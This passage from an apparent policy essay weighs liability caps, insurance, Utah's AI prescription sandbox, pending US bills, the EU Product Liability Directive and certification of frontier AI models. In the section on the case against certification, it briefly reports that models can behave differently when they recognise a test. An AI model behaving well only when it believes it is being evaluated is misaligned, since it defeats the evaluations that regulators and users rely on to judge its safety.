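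Nuclear power has faced this problem for decades. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) compares it with frontier AI because a disaster in either industry could exceed the industry's ability to compensate victims. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident at any reactor, pay into a shared pool. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and the Price-Anderson Act caps operators' liability at that amount. The paper notes that the cap does not limit the risk of harm. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

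Kierans and colleagues describe a possible bargain in which AI companies would adopt rigorous safety standards in return for a liability cap, and a federal body would certify their practices. They note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by other people if poor security made it possible, and they would keep AI companies similarly responsible for misuse. The arrangement would probably encourage better safety records, but victims or taxpayers would bear any loss above the cap, and few of them will have agreed to that.

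Compulsory insurance would solve part of the problem. The maximum probable loss rules already require launch operators to arrange cover before they fly. With similar cover for AI agents, a victim could collect up to the policy limit even if the company went bankrupt. The premium would add some of the cost of harm to third parties to the product's price, so the people who benefit from an agent would pay more of that cost. An insurer could also require testing or charge less for a safer design.

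Insurance would not cover a loss larger than the insurance market can absorb, and money cannot undo a death. AI losses might also occur together. A house fire in Leeds does not make one in Bristol more likely, so an insurer covering homes in both cities can expect to pay only a few claims at a time, but a flaw in a popular AI model could affect millions of customers on the same day. Insurers might respond by excluding the disasters that outsiders most need them to cover.

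Shavell found that compulsory insurance encourages companies to take proper care if insurers can see how careful they are, but can make companies less careful if insurers cannot. An insurer would therefore need test results, incident records and someone qualified to check them before it could set a sensible price. It could learn almost nothing from signed consent forms about how often an agent hurts people who never signed one.

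## Laws and bills that allow or forbid consent in place of AI safety rules

Unlike insurers setting premiums, courts and regulators have to follow the law on what signed consent forms can do. Lawmakers have started to write that law for AI. Some schemes excuse companies from safety rules while they try out a product, and others stop companies from using their terms to avoid paying for harm. The schemes that excuse companies let officials relax a rule, but none lets a user do so by agreeing to a risk.

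### Utah's sandbox and a proposed national one

Utah has a regulatory sandbox for AI, in which officials suspend some of the usual rules so that a company can test a new product for a limited time. Doctronic, a health company, uses AI to renew prescriptions under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The AI may extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new treatment or renew controlled drugs. The drugs it may renew still include blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeats, so a mistake could seriously hurt someone.

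Senator Ted Cruz of Texas proposed a national version in the U.S. Senate, the *SANDBOX Act* (2025). AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed the bill as not yet enacted in February 2026 (AGORA, *SANDBOX Act*, 2025).

| | Utah's agreement with Doctronic | SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|
| What users must be told | Who the company is, that they are dealing with AI, how it uses their data, how to complain | Who the company is, that it lacks the usual authorisation (if so), that the product is temporary, that a product under test may fail and what risks the agency found, that the company can still be sued or prosecuted, how to complain |
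| Must users acknowledge this? | Yes | No, a public website is enough |
| Duties relaxed | State licensing rules for prescription renewals and some telehealth duties, including keeping patients' records | Any federal agency rule named in the waiver |
| How long | 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more | Two years, renewable up to ten |
| Right to sue | Kept for users and third parties | Kept for consumers |

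Neither disclosure would produce informed consent by itself. A Doctronic patient must acknowledge the disclosure, but it does not have to mention the chance that the AI will renew a drug she should stop taking. Under the company's proposal, patients will also consent to take part and can ask for a human physician at any point. Access to a physician matters more than the acknowledgement because it gives patients a real alternative. The SANDBOX Act would give users more useful information, but on a website that most would probably never visit.

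Both schemes separate permission to operate from liability for harm. The SANDBOX Act protects only a consumer's right to actual damages or a court order, and does not mention bystanders. A bystander would probably keep her ordinary negligence claim, because the waiver covers only agency rules. But courts often treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, and a company with a waiver could argue that the rule did not apply to it.

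### Who judges the risk

Doctronic's patients depend mainly on staged checks by physicians. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal after it has gone out. After that, they check a monthly sample of 5–10%. If physicians found no dangerous mistake in the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 84, at the 95% confidence level. After 1,250 patients without one, it could still be as high as 1 in 418, which is not low enough to reassure a patient on a blood thinner.

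In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, saying it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that every refill needs a new clinical decision, since a patient may develop side effects or stay on an outdated drug for years. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent the next day.

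The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that the state had received no reports of a serious safety incident about three months into the pilot. At that point, a medical practitioner still had to authorise every renewal. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

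The board's complaint about the process seems fair, because patients were relying on the state to judge a risk they could not judge themselves, and the state had not asked its own doctors first. New proposals will also go to outside clinical and technical evaluators, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Another Utah pilot, run by Nolla Health, lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne creams. Physicians approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review them daily for the next 500, and then check a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported that Nolla worked with the Medical Board before launching. The law professor Sara Gerke told the publication that a state sandbox cannot waive federal requirements, and asked whether the product needed the FDA's permission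 as a medical device. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the earlier refill programme.

Under the SANDBOX Act, a company would have to describe the foreseeable risks and explain why the benefits outweigh them. The federal agency responsible for the rule would then have 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed the deadline, the White House science office could presume that the agency had no objection. The head of that office could also overturn a refusal.

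The benefits that count include new jobs and "the operational efficiency of the business of the applicant". A company's efficiency gives other people little reason to accept a danger unless they share in the gain. The agency would have to seek advice from the private sector and technical experts, but the bill does not specifically require it to ask the people exposed to the danger.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* argues that Cruz's bill would let developers experiment "while still preserving accountability", and that the results would help legislators keep rules up to date. That could work, since companies would have to report harm to consumers within 72 hours. But the science office would have to renew a waiver on request unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement. *Letter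 opposing S. 2750 (Cruz)*, from the consumer group NCLC, objects to waivers of up to a decade, and the spaceflight learning period is a reason to take that objection seriously.

### Rules that void the user's agreement

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would ban and make unenforceable any contract term that waives a user's rights, rules out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably limits liability" for harm the bill covers. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025, and PolicySoup's bill tracker, *AI LEAD Act* (2025), lists it as still there.

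A $100 cap on compensation for a serious injury would almost certainly be unreasonable. Unlike the usual American rule against product liability disclaimers, the bill would also apply to financial losses, such as money lost because a chatbot answered a tax question incorrectly. The user would still have to prove that a defect or carelessness caused the loss.

Warnings would still have a limited role. A developer would not have to warn about a danger that is obvious to an ordinary user, but courts would presume that no danger is obvious to a user under 18. A developer could also be strictly liable to users and bystanders for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product.

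The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would void any contract term that waives or limits claims under the act, even if the limit is reasonable. It would also void promises by other companies to cover a frontier developer's liability. The institute published the bill in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt, and it has no legal force until one does.

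The drawback of this strictness is that a hospital with good lawyers could not accept a lower liability cap in return for a lower price, and a consumer could not choose a discounted subscription modeled on the skydiving contract in *Jones v. Dressel*. Consumers seem to lose little, since no leading chatbot company offers them such a choice. Businesses lose more, and the AI LEAD Act's use of the word "unreasonably" is better suited to their contracts. The federal bill would also have an advantage in dealing with arbitration clauses, because federal arbitration law often overrides state laws that try to ban them.

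The model bill would change how courts view an AI agent's approval prompts by requiring them to consider whether someone could realistically have prevented the harm. A control that is impractical to use would not by itself protect the developer from liability. Suppose an agent deletes a hospital's files after its user clicks "approve" for the sixtieth time that day. The developer could still cite the click, but the hospital could cite evidence that people stop noticing dangerous commands after dozens of prompts.

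The European Union's *Product Liability Directive* (2024) bars companies from excluding or limiting their liability to an injured person by contract. A 1985 directive had a similar ban, and the new one makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. Member states must apply the new directive from December 9, 2026, to products that reach the market after that date.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. A court can reduce the compensation if the victim was also at fault. Under the directive's explanatory text, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a company cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger. The directive therefore gives a chatbot's "sole risk" clause much less scope than American law does.

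The directive normally lets a company avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence does not depend on whether the user agreed to the risk. It would not cover a danger that an available test would have revealed, so it matters whether the company skipped such a test, as with the Titan submersible's unknown risks.

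### What stands closest to certification

Liability rules apply after someone has been hurt. Several governments also have rules, or plans for rules, about what a developer must do earlier. This is how they stood in early December 2026:

| Rule | Status | What it requires | Check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework and incident reports | The company publishes its own assessment by the time it releases a model |
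| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | No outside approval |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | An audit of the developer, not approval of each model |
| EU AI Act | Duties for models with systemic risk since August 2025 | Testing, reduction of risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | The company tests, but needs no approval |
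| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Depends on what the auditors examine |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval of advanced models | Yes, by the federal government |

Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create something close to safety certification for each advanced model, and that certification would depend on a standard good enough to test against. The other rules would give the public more evidence than a consent form does, but a company could comply with them and still release a model that no outsider had judged safe.

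California's law aims mainly at disasters. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. A developer could follow its published framework perfectly and still sell a chatbot that handles suicidal teenagers badly. (California's companion-chatbot law covers part of that gap.)

Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit can reveal that a company has been ignoring its own safety rules, something a user could not find out. But a company that releases a model every few months could release several between audits.

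The EU's duties come closer to a check on each model. Companies that sign its voluntary code of practice, as most leading American developers have, agree to send regulators a safety report before release and normally to involve outside evaluators. Regulators can demand changes later, but the company does not have to wait for their agreement before releasing the model.

Six companies have agreed under the White House accord to hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply. Companies can also withdraw from the commitment because it is voluntary.

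### Courts and regulators

Lawsuits could make developers careful without any of these checks. The Future of Life Institute promotes its bill partly for this reason. Its *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) promises a strong incentive for safe products "WITHOUT creating additional regulation".

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give lawsuits a more modest, "subsidiary" role in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. They would use tort law to fill the gap until regulation is in place and to support it afterwards. Courts can respond to a new kind of accident without waiting for an agency to update its rules. Companies may also find courts harder to influence, because there are many courts in different states. Following the regulations does not automatically protect a company from being sued, so companies have a reason to do more than the minimum.

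However, victims may never learn that AI was involved in their loss, cases can take years, and most settle before a judge clarifies the law. Van der Merwe and colleagues also describe a problem like the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models. Each model would earn its maker $100 million and cause $200 million in harm, for which the maker would have to pay. The companies estimate the harm at $80 million, $150 million, $200 million, $250 million and $320 million. The average estimate is correct, but the first company still releases its model because it expects to earn more than it would pay. The threat of a lawsuit stops only the other four, which were already more likely to be careful. A rule requiring all five to run the same test could stop the first company too.

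Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who co-wrote the essay, gives courts a larger role in a later article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He defends negligence as the main basis for suing the developers of general-purpose models. He prefers it to strict liability because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. He would also make negligence easier to prove. For example, if a model behaved in a way closely resembling a crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless.

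Yet Ramakrishnan also concludes that liability alone is inadequate and "in certain respects perverse". A developer that looks for dangers creates records that a victim's lawyer could later use against it, so developers have a reason not to look. He therefore calls for government bodies or neutral experts with the power to ensure that developers investigate.

A rule based on informed consent would also give companies a reason to test less. If a company had to tell users every danger it knew about, each new test could add another alarming paragraph to its sign-up page, while a company that tested less could honestly publish a shorter warning.

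As a partial remedy, the Future of Life Institute's bill would require developers to keep test results and incident records for at least six years, and would let a court assume the worst about any that were missing. This would make it risky to destroy evidence or fail to record it. A developer that never ran a test could also fare badly in court, because judges would consider whether its testing was reasonable. But they would do so only after someone had sued, whereas a regulator could ask for the results before release.

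### The case against certification

Perhaps the best objection to certification is that nobody has an agreed test for whether a general-purpose model is safe, whereas engineers know roughly how to test whether a parachute opens. Models can also behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it thought it was being tested. A regulator could therefore certify a model that behaves well in tests but not after release.

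A weak certificate would do more harm if lawmakers let it protect companies from lawsuits. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even conditional protection would give companies less reason to improve on the required tests. For now, a regulator could certify that outsiders had repeated a list of tests and that the results were within published limits, without certifying that the system was safe. The certificate would lapse after a major update. Immature tests are also a weak argument for relying on consent, because users would be deciding with the same poor evidence.

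Delay is another serious objection. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have areas with too few primary care doctors, and patients who cannot renew a prescription may go without their medicine. Whether a review is worth the delay depends on numbers that are hard to know. Suppose a medical model would save 400 lives a year, so delaying it three months for a review would lead to 100 deaths. If there is a 1 in 50 chance that the model has a flaw that would kill 10,000 people, and the review would catch it, the review saves 200 lives on average and is worth the delay. If the chance is 1 in 200, the review saves only 50 lives on average and is not worth the delay.

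That calculation favours quick reviews for most products and longer ones where a mistake could be very large. It also favours staged releases, because a few hundred closely monitored patients can benefit while the evidence accumulates.

Certification could also protect the largest companies from competition. A $20 million review would be a small cost for OpenAI or Google but might put a start-up out of business, and the established companies would have the most staff available to advise the regulator on what to test. New York's law reduces this problem by applying its framework duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its model is. It might be better to exempt less capable models and have the government pay for some of the testing of the others,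 although taxpayers may reasonably dislike paying for it.

### Accepting a risk on the public's behalf

People who share a danger cannot each have a veto, but a legislature can claim to accept the danger for them, as a kind of collective authorisation, because voters choose its members and can remove them.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he sets out 16 conditions for doing this responsibly. They include the following:

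- There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits.
- Those in charge contain the risks, expand gradually, monitor the results, and can stop.
- The people exposed are informed, can influence the experiment and can withdraw.
- A democratically legitimate body has approved it.
- Vulnerable people get extra protection, and the dangers and benefits are fairly shared.
- Harm is reversible, or victims receive compensation.

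Legislative approval is therefore only one of Van de Poel's conditions. To meet the others, officials would also have to justify the experiment, much as an ethics board has to justify a drug trial before anyone can volunteer.

Utah's prescription pilots do fairly well by this test. The legislature created the programme, the pilots start small, the state can end Doctronic's agreement at any time, and patients can still see a doctor or sue. The pilots do less well on consultation, since even the Medical Board had no say before Doctronic launched.

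Releasing a frontier model to hundreds of millions of people at once is much harder to defend. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), others can keep using their copies. Someone endangered by another person's AI agent cannot opt out. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos fits the condition of gradual expansion better, though the company chose that arrangement without legislative approval.

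A legislature also has authority only over its own territory. Utah can accept a risk for its residents, and most of the danger from its acne pilot will fall on them. California's lawmakers regulate the company being sued over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, but nobody in that Canadian town could vote in their elections. A government that wants to authorise a model whose failures could hurt people abroad would need those people's governments to agree, or at least to have the test results and a way for their citizens to claim compensation.
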